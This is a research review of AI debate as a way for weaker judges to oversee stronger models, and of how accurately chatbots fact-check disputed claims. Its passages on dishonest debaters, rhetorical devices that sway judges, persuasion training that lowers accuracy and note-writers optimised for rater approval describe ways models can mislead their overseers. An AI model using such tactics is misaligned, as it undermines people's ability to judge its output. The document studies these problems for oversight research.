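The evidence for the second condition is weaker. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show what would happen if only one failed. The checking rates also cover only verdicts that turned out to be right. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June update of the same research by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, reports that for the larger Qwen pairing on code, the judge's recall, the share of cases it labelled correctly, fell from 0.88 when the critic was right to 0.47 when it was wrong. Questions the critic gets wrong are probably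 harder, which would explain some of the fall, but the researchers suspect that the judge is often "rubber stamping" the critic's view despite instructions to check for itself.

If they are right, the judge contributes little, and developers could get much the same verdicts by asking the critic directly. In the three pairings that gained, the judge's macro-F1 after a debate was within three points of the critic's. Relying on the critic is harmless as long as the critic is trying to be right. Here the critic was free to agree with the solver and had no incentive to mislead, unlike Bob in the original game. Julian Michael, who led the 2023 study with human debaters, objected in a comment on the update that this setup is closer to a grader with extra steps than to adversarial debate.

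Michael also worried that macro-F1 might overstate the benefit of debate, because it gives higher scores to judges who divide their verdicts more evenly between "right" and "wrong". Elasky and colleagues replied with figures for plain accuracy, which rose by 7.6 to 10.9 points in the three successful pairings, so the gains are not just a product of macro-F1.

The update added competition mathematics, and debate now beat consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and task. For the gpt-oss pairing, debate had no advantage over consultancy on code but led by 6.4 points on mathematics. That lead arose because consultancy lowered the judge's score, from 0.750 with the solution alone to 0.682, while debate left it almost unchanged at 0.746. The larger Qwen judge did benefit from debate, rising from 0.641 with the solution alone to 0.690.

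The researchers call their two conditions a hypothesis that fits five pairings, and they warn that the pairings that gained were also the most capable. A broader difference in ability could explain both the gains and the conditions. Every judge came from the same company as its debaters, so judge and debaters may share blind spots.

### Why rebuttals added so little

In the three successful pairings, the judge did as well after reading only the solution and the first critique as after the whole debate. The verdicts were the same in 94% to 99% of cases. Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues had also found that extra rounds did not make judges more accurate overall.

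This fits poorly with the theory of debate, in which Alice's replies and Bob's further objections lead the judge to a point that is easy to settle. One explanation is that on code and puzzles, the first critique often reaches that point. If a critic supplies an input on which a program fails, the judge can work through it at once. Disputes about evidence may need more rounds, as the one about undersea volcanoes did. Untrained debaters may also be bad at rebuttal. In DeepMind's training experiments, a rebuttal did help when the judge was weak.

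### When a little checking makes a judge worse

An experiment with fictional worlds found that giving judges a way to check debaters' claims doesn't always help. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about three invented continents, such as whether a blockade had strengthened one country's economy. Only the debaters had a page-long description of each world, but the judge could query another model a limited number of times to check whether the description supported a statement.

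| Questions the judge could ask | Dishonest side won, large judge | Dishonest side won, small judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

Each figure comes from 318 debates. The large judge, which was the same model as the debaters, made more than four times as many mistakes with one question as with none. It made no mistakes with 20 questions, but that result covers only 39 debates, too few to show that 20 questions are better than none.

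Two kinds of mistake explain most of the decline. Sometimes the judge asked about a statement that the description supported except for one detail it didn't mention, such as whether a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description mentioned the payment but not whether it was disputed, and the answering model replied "no", which made the honest debater appear to be lying. In other cases the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant claim from the dishonest side and then trusted that side's conclusion. The small judge was especially prone to this second mistake.

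Part of the problem was the answering model, which should have replied that the text did not address the point. The dishonest debaters also seem to have been unconvincing, since the large judge could nearly always identify them without knowing anything about the world. Even so, people make both mistakes when they read fact-checks. Someone can confirm that COVID-19 first appeared in a city with a virus laboratory without learning whether the virus came from that laboratory.

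### Testing the two conditions on a contested claim

Developers could test the first condition on well-established facts that people deny. They would have the critic and the judge separately assess a few hundred claims about climate or vaccines, without a debate, and compare how often each agreed with the scientific findings. If the critic did no better than the judge, developers could expect little from a debate between the two.

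The answers used for scoring would have to be correct. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that in earlier debates on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, judges accepted 90% of the solutions marked wrong, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. The researchers traced the increase to faults in the tasks. One task asked for a series covering a range of dates, including the first and last, so 1 to 10 January should give ten entries, but the test was written to accept only nine. A debater could truthfully defend ten entries, and a judge who agreed was counted as mistaken. Fact-checkers' labels leave at least as much room for defensible disagreement, so in debates about political statements, good arguments against doubtful labels could lower a judge's measured accuracy.

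Nobody can test the first condition directly on the origin of COVID-19. Developers could use disputes that scientists have since settled, but the outcomes are probably in the models' training data. A critic that was trained on the outcome of one dispute may be no better than the judge at weighing evidence in a new one. The condition could apply to the morality of abortion only on factual points, such as what the law says.

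The second condition is easier to observe. A researcher can read a verdict and see whether the judge opened the cited study or only repeated the critic's description of it, even without knowing which side is right. But this only works when there is a source for the judge to open. If a debate about COVID-19 depends on how many early cases went unrecorded, a careful judge can confirm that the records are missing, but then has to decide how much that matters with nothing further to check.

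## Tests of debate on judges who already hold a view

People who read a debate about vaccines usually have a view before it starts. Experiments with hidden stories can't show how debate affects such people, because few judges have an opinion about a story they haven't read. Two experiments have tested whether debate makes people with prior views more accurate, and a third has tested how easily rhetoric shifts a verdict.

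### COVID-19 claims and little-known technology

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues surveyed 650 Americans about COVID-19 and chose 68 of them as judges. Half held mainstream views, and the rest were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work.

The ground truth came from CheckCOVID, a collection of claims that experts had labelled true or false after checking them against journal articles. Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o screen the claims on criteria such as whether the wrong answer was plausible, and then picked 121 by hand. One was that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps hospital patients with COVID-19. Others were less controversial, such as the claim that men often have more antibodies than women after exposure to the virus.

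Two copies of GPT-4o debated for three rounds, one arguing for "true" and the other for "false", and the judge could question them. The debaters could cite web pages that the researchers had collected, including misinformation supporting the false answer, but the judge couldn't open the pages. In the consultancies, a single copy defended an answer chosen at random. Judges gave a verdict and a confidence level before and after each of 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

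*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a paper for the 2026 NeurIPS conference on machine learning, covers ten subjects on which most people have weaker views, such as 3D-printed organs and supersonic aircraft. For each subject, the researchers wrote one true and one false general statement, and ten pairs of specific statements that fit them. For example, the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, but someone who thinks nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably think it only funded exploratory research into them. The researchers took the true statements from sources such as NASA but did not have experts check them.

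The researchers also balanced the judges, so that about half began with the true general belief and half with the false one. This gave the debates enough mistakes to correct, and let the researchers measure how often a debate misleads people who start out right. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and each of the 507 participants judged only one session.

### Debate against a single adviser

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
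|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| COVID-19, sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| Technology, true general belief | 61.7% | 70.2% | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Technology, false general belief | 20.0% | 44.4% | 37.5% | 34.4% |

On the COVID-19 claims, judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate and 60.0% after a consultancy. Debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points for both mainstream judges and sceptics, but consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate. Debate's lead over consultancy was therefore larger for mainstream judges (15.2 points) than for sceptics (4.7 points), though this difference could be due to chance. Rahman and colleagues report, based on these leads, that debate helped mainstream judges most. When a consultant argued against a correct first answer, mainstream judges gave it up about 60% of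 the time and sceptics 39%. Sceptics may be warier of a lone adviser, but the experiment did not test this.

Part of debate's ten-point lead may reflect who the judges were. The consultancies came first, and Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Their first answers were about as accurate as the full group's, so they knew little more about COVID-19. But careful, practised judges might have done better after any kind of discussion.

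In the technology experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who read a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among the 80 who took part in a consultancy. Chance could explain the gap between the two final figures, so the changes of mind are more informative. Of the 54 people who were wrong before a debate, 19 switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who were right switched to the wrong one. In consultancies, 16 people switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, which is roughly what would happen if people simply followed an adviser who was wrong half the time.

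### How firmly people held their views

The sceptics in the COVID-19 experiment began almost as accurate as the mainstream judges, so a person's general outlook had little to do with whether they got a specific claim right. This weakens the experiment as a test of prior beliefs. In the technology experiment, a false general belief usually did lead to a wrong answer, but people were not very confident in their answers, averaging 58 out of 100 before a debate. Even so, those who started with the false general belief were wrong more often than right after the debate.

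Rahman and colleagues also grouped their judges by initial confidence. Debate corrected 61.5% of the wrong answers judges had given with low confidence, but only 33.3% of those given with high confidence. Consultancy corrected 41.9% of the high-confidence errors, although the difference from debate could be due to chance. Debate was clearly better at preserving correct answers. Highly confident judges abandoned a correct answer in 13.1% of cases after a debate and 26.7% after a consultancy. This is a mixed result for facts that are well established but publicly denied, since the people who most need correcting are often the most certain.

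Debate also improved calibration. The judges' Brier score, where lower is better, fell from 0.272 to 0.231 after debates but rose from 0.266 to 0.335 after consultancies, in which they heard only one adviser. Always answering "50%" would score 0.25, so judges would have scored better after consultancies by giving that answer every time.

### Whether a correction carries over

A debate would be more valuable if it also corrected related mistakes. The technology experiment tested for this by having 89 people read a debate on one question and then answer another on the same subject. For instance, a judge might read a debate about American policy in the 1970s and then have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight.

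These judges were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as people who answered the question they had read about. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit transfers, but the plausible range is 49% to 67%, which includes the accuracy expected from guessing. The researchers had also told both debaters to argue in line with the general statement on their side, so a debater discussing American policy could mention that Concorde had carried passengers. A judge who learned that fact could answer the second question without getting any better at weighing arguments.

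### Models as judges

Rahman and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o as the judge. In one version, they gave it the age, politics, education and COVID-19 beliefs of a real participant. With these personas, it judged correctly after 78.5% of debates when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they did not. The human judges were correct after 70.1% of debates, and GPT-4o without a persona after 69.8%.

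It is not clear why personas helped, especially as many of them held sceptical views. They did not make the model judge more like the people it was imitating. After debates, its verdicts matched those of the corresponding person 66.1% of the time with a persona and 67.9% without one. In the consultancies, the instructions for judges with personas also contained extra rules about evidence, so the persona may not have been the only difference.

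The researchers also tested climate claims, but only with model judges. The judges' accuracy rose when a consultant argued for the right answer and fell sharply when the consultant argued for the wrong one. Debates gave steadier results. The set had 146 true claims and 37 false ones, so a judge that always answered "true" would have been right about 80% of the time.

The technology experiment gave less encouraging results for models. The table shows accuracy before and after a debate, first for models with no instructions about what to believe, then for models instructed to hold a general belief that was true for half of them and false for the rest.

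| Judge | No assigned belief | Assigned belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

Without an assigned belief, only GPT-5.2's gain was statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's decline fell just short of significance. A much smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models already knew most of the answers, so the debaters had little to tell them. People gained more, possibly because they did not already know most of the answers.

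The results with assigned beliefs are harder to interpret. The accuracy of GPT-5.2 with a false belief fell even lower, from 16.7% to 5.6%. Its instructions were to answer authentically from the assigned point of view, but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that keeps the false belief may only be playing its assigned role, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a model would treat a mistake it had learned in training.

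### Voting and discussion among judges

The technology experiment tested whether juries would help in practice by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counting each group's votes. The members of each group had judged separately. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's stated confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, a net gain of only two groups in each case.

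Some of that improvement comes from majority voting itself, which magnifies how far the individual judges' accuracy is above or below 50%. If three judges make independent mistakes, the majority is right about 65% of the time when each judge is right 60% of the time, and about 43% when each is right 45% of the time.

Discussion did not clearly improve people's accuracy. In one part of the experiment, 127 participants read a debate and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. When people talked to two language models that defended opposite answers, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase could be due to chance.

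Discussion among models could make them less accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Copies in the minority changed their answer 53.8% of the time and those in the majority only 5.1%, whichever side was right. In panels of seven copies that did not have to agree, judges in the minority switched to the majority's answer about twice as often when the minority was right as when it was wrong.

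Panels of seven drawn from five different models did better. Discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, and judges in a mistaken minority were now the ones more likely to switch to the majority's view. The judges on these panels also had varied personas, so it is unclear whether the mix of models or of personas made the difference.

### Rhetoric that moves verdicts

A judge without strong beliefs can still be swayed by the way a debater argues. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* describes an experiment with four detective stories, in which one debater accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Both worked from the same facts and had instructions not to invent any. In most debates, the researchers had one side use a rhetorical device:

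- anchoring, which plants an idea early and returns to it
- verbosity, which makes an argument longer and adds a supporting reason
- logical fallacies
- unnecessary jargon

There were two versions of the debate for each combination of story, device and side, plus one plain debate per story, for a total of 68 debates. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a suspect.

The devices moved verdicts by 8.6 points towards the side that used them, with a plausible range of 2.9 to 14.2. The researchers define the shift as

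shift = ½ × [P(A wins when A uses a device) − P(A wins when B uses one)]

A side that would otherwise win half its debates would therefore win about 59% when it used a device and 41% when its opponent did. The estimates for individual devices ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None was statistically significant on its own, because only a fraction of the participants saw each device.

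Six language models judged each generated debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model moved towards the side with the device and none moved away. Otherwise they generated it again. The 8.6 points therefore apply to rhetoric that had already worked on at least one model, and ordinary jargon or long-windedness might have a smaller effect. However, reinforcement learning selects arguments in a similar way, because it trains a model to repeat whatever persuaded the judge.

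Only 30% of participants correctly named the side that had used a device. Those participants chose that side 48% of the time, while the rest chose it 63% of the time. Spotting the device may have helped them resist it, but participants were asked which side had used it after they gave their verdict, and people may be quicker to see bias in a side they have already rejected.

People were also right more often when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first (63% versus 41%). The researchers treat this as an effect of speaking order. But the order never changed within a story, so the two figures come from different pairs of stories, and one pair may have been harder.

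### Do the experiments conflict?

These experiments mostly measure different things. The COVID-19 and technology experiments compare people's answers before and after a debate between evenly matched models. The detective experiment compares debates in which one side or the other has an extra advantage, and it has no condition in which people give a verdict without a debate. Debate can make people more accurate on average and still reward rhetoric.

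Nobody has tested these devices on COVID-19 claims, but if a dishonest debater could use them to lower accuracy there by 8.6 points, judges would end up at about 61%, slightly below where they started. In training, both debaters would probably learn the same devices, since they are usually copies of one model. Nobody knows whether the effects would then cancel out, because only one side used a device in the detective experiment.

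The results for model judges conflict. Rahman and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy with every model judge they compared, but in the technology experiment Claude Sonnet 4 did about as well after debate as after consultancy. One likely reason is that the COVID-19 debaters had web pages the judge had not seen, whereas the technology debaters had only what they had learned in training, much of which the judges had learned too. In other experiments too, debate has helped more when the debaters had a text that the judge could not read.

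### Does training for persuasion lower accuracy?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) measured how making a model more persuasive affects the truth of its claims. Nearly 77,000 British adults each talked with one of 19 models instructed to change their mind on a political issue. Many of these issues depend partly on values, so no final opinion counted as correct. But the models also made 466,769 factual claims, which the researchers had another model check by searching the web. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

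In one experiment, the researchers trained a reward model to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies and used the one with the highest score. With two open models, this moved opinions by a further 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Training the same models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points but made no clear difference to persuasion, so training on persuasive material does not always make a model less truthful.

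Instructions could reduce accuracy far more than the reward model did. The most persuasive strategy was to give people plenty of facts and evidence. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to do this, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

The falsehoods do not seem to be what persuaded people. When told to make up information, a large Llama model made more false claims but changed no more minds. A likelier explanation is that making many claims persuades people, and that models which make many claims get more of them wrong.

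Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found further support for this when they compared models with people, including 56 elite competitive debaters. Although the debaters had chosen the issues and been paid for about eight hours of preparation, the models moved opinions by 4.6 points more. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had since been coached. Listeners were poor at noticing errors, with almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a speaker's claims that were false and whether listeners thought the speaker had made things up.

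These conversations resemble consultancies, because nobody argued the other side. In a debate, an opponent could point out false claims, but could not answer 37 claims in 100 words. Every speech should therefore have a length limit, because a judge may count unanswered claims in the speaker's favour. No experiment has yet shown whether adding an opponent to this kind of training would prevent the loss of accuracy.

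A change of mind can also wear off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The COVID-19 and technology experiments recorded people's final verdicts at the end of the session, so they don't show whether a sceptic who accepted a claim after a debate would still accept it months later.

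## Model verdicts on facts disputed in public

Most people who ask a chatbot about a disputed claim get an answer from a single model, usually after it searches the web, rather than a debate. The evidence is clear for false rumours, official rules and much political misinformation, so researchers can check how often the model is right. Their results vary widely. In one test from 2026, chatbots debunked false stories about three quarters of the time. In another study, a chatbot's verdicts matched those of professional fact-checkers little more than half the time.

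### Repeating a fact-check or weighing the evidence

A chatbot can reach the right verdict on a rumour by finding and repeating a published fact-check. It can also weigh the evidence itself, for example by tracing the rumour to its first source and comparing it with official records. Users may not notice which method it used, but the first doesn't work for new rumours that no one has checked yet.

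In June 2025, during the conflict between Israel and Iran, a false claim spread that flight-tracking data showed Chinese cargo planes taking military aid to Iran. NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked 11 chatbots about the claim, and six repeated it as fact. An X account that answers users' questions, run by the AI search company Perplexity, replied that "multiple credible reports" confirmed a landing.

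Once someone has published a fact-check, a model can often answer correctly by repeating it. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) describes cases in which Grok, the chatbot built into X, answered correctly and cited professional fact-checkers, including the Persian-language site Factnameh. Test design can accidentally reward this. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that in the study described earlier, which scored models against PolitiFact's verdicts, the models cited PolitiFact more than any other source. A model with web search could therefore look up the verdicts used to score it.

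Models can still answer incorrectly after a fact-check has been published. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, put neutral questions about fake images and false claims to ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models. Some models gave misinformation both before and after the charity published its articles on the claims. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* reports "dozens of major errors" in this trial.

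### Propaganda put to chatbots and search engines

For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard compared chatbots with the search engines they may replace. They wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. One question was neutral ("did this happen?") and the other was worded as if the story were true ("why did this happen?"). In mid-July they put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access, and to Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex.

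NPR checked whether each answer began by correcting the story, accurately analysed the premise or the sources at any point, and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did all three counted as a debunk, one that did none as a complete failure, and anything else as muddled.

The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. All six chatbots corrected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery. Meta AI did worse on a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France after medical treatment. It attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

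The chatbots also had a lower rate of complete failure than the search engines, while the AI summaries that appear above search results had a higher one. NPR had to use a different standard for search results, because a list of links has no verdict. A results page failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically, so one good link was enough to pass. The chatbots did better even though this standard is generous to search engines, since a user might click one of the bad links.

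Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's were in between. But Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result is based on fewer than 15 answers. Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links. Microsoft responded that its answers are grounded in search results and that it encourages users to check the sources.

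Bad sources may explain some of the failures. Claude cited state-aligned sites more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, told NPR that a chatbot usually gives a better answer when asked to look at the evidence again. NPR did not test this. Unlike the pressure that leads to sycophancy, such a request doesn't reveal which answer the user wants.

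NewsGuard's own audits give similar failure rates. In NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January. The figure was 35% in August 2025 and 18% in August 2024, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). NewsGuard tests claims that are in the news at the time, so the changes may reflect the difficulty of the claims as well as changes in the chatbots.

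### The same question every day

NPR and NewsGuard collected one answer to each question. A chatbot that answers a question correctly nine days out of ten has a 90% chance of passing such a test on that question, but over ten weeks it would give the wrong answer on about seven days.

For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact-checkers and data scientists asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* gives the number of models as five. The team read and scored the repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to topics such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. It used five criteria:

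- factuality
- transparency about sources and uncertainty
- timeliness
- consistency over time and across different wordings
- civic responsibility, which includes balance and not amplifying misinformation

Full Fact found that many answers were reliable and that no model repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. The weaknesses were mostly in details that change over time or from place to place. Some chatbots presented outdated figures or policies as current, and several gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as though they applied throughout. Full Fact also found a handful of clear inconsistencies, and in one case a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

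Many of these questions did not require a model to weigh conflicting evidence. If the government has changed a benefit rate, the model needs to find the current page and notice its date to answer well. But such an error can matter more to a user than a wrong verdict on a rumour, because it may affect what benefits the person can claim.

### Voting rules

American voting rules pose the same problem, because they differ between states and change between elections. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, weeks before the midterm elections, 14% of their answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

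Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of its safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit told NPR that Claude's results were comparable on the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers about elections.

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by ISD, a research institute that studies disinformation, rated 29% of answers to general questions in English as incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, about twice the 14% in the other test. Most of the difference comes from counting incomplete answers. ISD found 6% of answers inaccurate and 6% outdated, which together is close to the other test's figure. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the date of the election as 4 November, a day late.

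Chatbots made cruder mistakes in 2024. In Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, about half of their answers to voters' questions were inaccurate, including one from Meta's Llama 2 that Californians could vote by text message. Developers can avoid many such errors by giving the model an authoritative source. The newsletter Anchor Change reported that OpenAI had arranged for ChatGPT to use information on registration, deadlines and polling places from the nonprofit Democracy Works, starting in autumn 2026. This helps the model relay voting information accurately, but has little bearing on how well it would judge a new rumour about election fraud.

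UK AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* found little evidence that using chatbots made people less informed, even with these errors. It reports that about one in eight British voters used them for information around the 2024 general election.

### "@grok is this true?"

On X, anyone can reply to a post and ask Grok whether it is true, and the answer appears publicly within seconds. For *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected about 1.67 million such requests in English, made to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025.

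Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts both had rated. On 13.6%, one rated the post true and the other false. In a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings matched those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's matched 57.7% of the time. The fact-checkers matched one another only 64.0% of the time. In a later version of the study with 188 posts, Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

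The 58% match rate is only slightly lower than the rate at which professionals agreed with each other, although it would be poor on questions with an agreed answer. Agreement is probably low partly because users ask about whatever they see, including exaggerations and half-truths, whereas fact-checkers usually choose claims they think they can settle.

Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, studied 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. They asked Perplexity's search model to judge a sample of the same posts. Where it could reach a verdict, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. These figures are much higher than 52.6%, partly because they leave out the posts that Grok had called mixed. Perplexity judged those separately and rated 100 of 167 accurate. Much of the disagreement between models therefore seems to be about borderline cases.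 Both models search the web, so some of their agreement may come from relying on the same pages.

Grok named a source or gave a link in 30.4% of its answers. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% offered no evidence. So in most cases a reader can't tell whether Grok repeated someone's fact-check or reached its own conclusion.

### Who accepts a chatbot's verdict

Renault and colleagues found that people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true for Perplexity. Users from both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans, and both chatbots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often. Earlier work with professional fact-checkers and ordinary people found the same pattern. The posts may have differed in accuracy, so the ratings alone do not show that the chatbots are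 biased.

In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, the chatbots' fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Participants' reactions depended on their party when they knew that a verdict came from Grok, but not when they knew that it came from Perplexity. But in an earlier experiment, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a model's fact-checks could make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

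### Notes written by models and rated by people

X also has a slower system called Community Notes, in which volunteers write short corrections to posts and other volunteers rate them. Since September 2025, X has also let AI systems propose notes. Their share of the notes that X displays rose from about 11% that December to about 18% in early January, according to Indicator, a publication about online deception. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that by June 2026, a single AI writer run by X's own team produced 52% of displayed notes.

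People still decide which notes appear, through a formula that looks for agreement between raters who usually disagree. In simplified form, it treats each rating as a sum:

rating ≈ average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's leaning × note's leaning)

Suppose the average rating is 0.5 and two equally lenient raters have leanings of −1 and +1. If the first rates a note 1 and the second rates it 0, a note leaning of −0.5 explains both ratings, so the note's helpfulness is 0. If both rate it 1, leaning can't explain both ratings, so the note's helpfulness must be 0.5. X displays notes whose helpfulness is high enough.

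In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months. One model searched for evidence, and another decided whether to write a note and, if so, drafted it. The system did not read existing notes. Volunteers rated its 1,614 notes and 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts.

On a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), politically neutral and left-leaning raters each scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones. Right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. When the same person rated both kinds of note on one post, the two tied in 71.0% of comparisons, the AI note scored higher in 15.8% and the human note scored higher in 13.2%. The AI notes therefore had a small advantage, which was largest for subjects such as health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources are easy to find.

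Raters' reasons suggest that they liked the AI notes for their sources and tone. They credited these notes with good sources more often than human notes and called them argumentative or biased less often. But among ratings that were less than fully positive, raters marked AI notes as incorrect about as often as human ones (24.0% and 22.6%). They also considered the AI notes unnecessary more often, frequently because the model had corrected a joke or an opinion.

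High ratings measure broad acceptance rather than truth. X's AI writer uses a version of Grok trained on Community Notes data, and it deletes notes that seem unlikely to earn a "helpful" rating. This resembles training a model against a judge, with the same risk that the model learns to produce whatever the judge rates highly. The raters' varied political views offer some protection. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate, though it does not show whether AI notes are equally accurate. If one political side rejects an established fact, a correct note about it may never get enough agreement to appear.

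Another gap in Community Notes is that X displays only notes that call a post misleading, never notes confirming that a post is true. But Wack and Warren found that Grok judged as true 51.4% of the posts on which it gave a clear verdict. Volunteers had written 2,981 notes confirming posts that users had asked about, and X displayed none of them.

### Why the results differ

These tests measure different abilities, and only some of them required a model to weigh evidence.

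| Test | Could the model look up the answer? | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| State propaganda | Possibly, since NewsGuard had checked every story | The model found a rebuttal or worked one out |
| Rumours, before Full Fact published | Only if someone else had checked them | The model may have weighed the evidence |
| Rumours, after Full Fact published | Yes | The model found and used a fact-check, or weighed the evidence |
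| Daily questions and voting rules | Usually, on official pages | The model found current information |
| Posts that users asked about on X | Sometimes | The model agreed with fact-checkers or another model |
| Community Notes | Sometimes | Raters with different politics found the note helpful |

The age of a claim matters partly because it affects what a search can find. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* describes a study by the company Forum AI in which chatbots made errors on 26% of questions about long-running topics and 44% of questions about breaking news. Morgan Wack told NPR that AI tools are also less accurate when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Language can also affect what a search finds. Stanford HAI found that chatbots relied heavily on English-language sources even for questions about news in other languages. NPR and NewsGuard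 tested only in English.

Two versions of the same chatbot can also perform differently. The version of Grok that developers can access directly agreed with fact-checkers more often than the version that replied on X, so testing one gives only a rough idea of how the other will perform.

The wording of questions can make a test harder. Half of the questions in the NPR test assumed that a false story was true, so a chatbot had to contradict the user to answer correctly. By contrast, someone who asks Grok "is this true?" has already expressed some doubt.

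The choice of claims can matter even more. Every story in the NPR test was false, so a chatbot that rejected everything would have got a perfect score. That chatbot would have been right on only about 49% of the posts that users asked Grok about, if Grok's own verdicts are correct.

People with political aims can also choose claims that favour their side. Issues & Insights (2026), an opinion site, described a test of four chatbots on 100 questions written to elicit falsehoods popular on the left or the right. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini repeated more falsehoods from the left, and Grok repeated more from the right. The expected answer to one question was that, on an average day, a child goes hungry because of poverty in 0.19% of American households with children. Broader measures, such as whether a family struggled to afford food at some point in the year, give much higher figures. A chatbot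 that used one of them could be marked wrong for answering a slightly different question.

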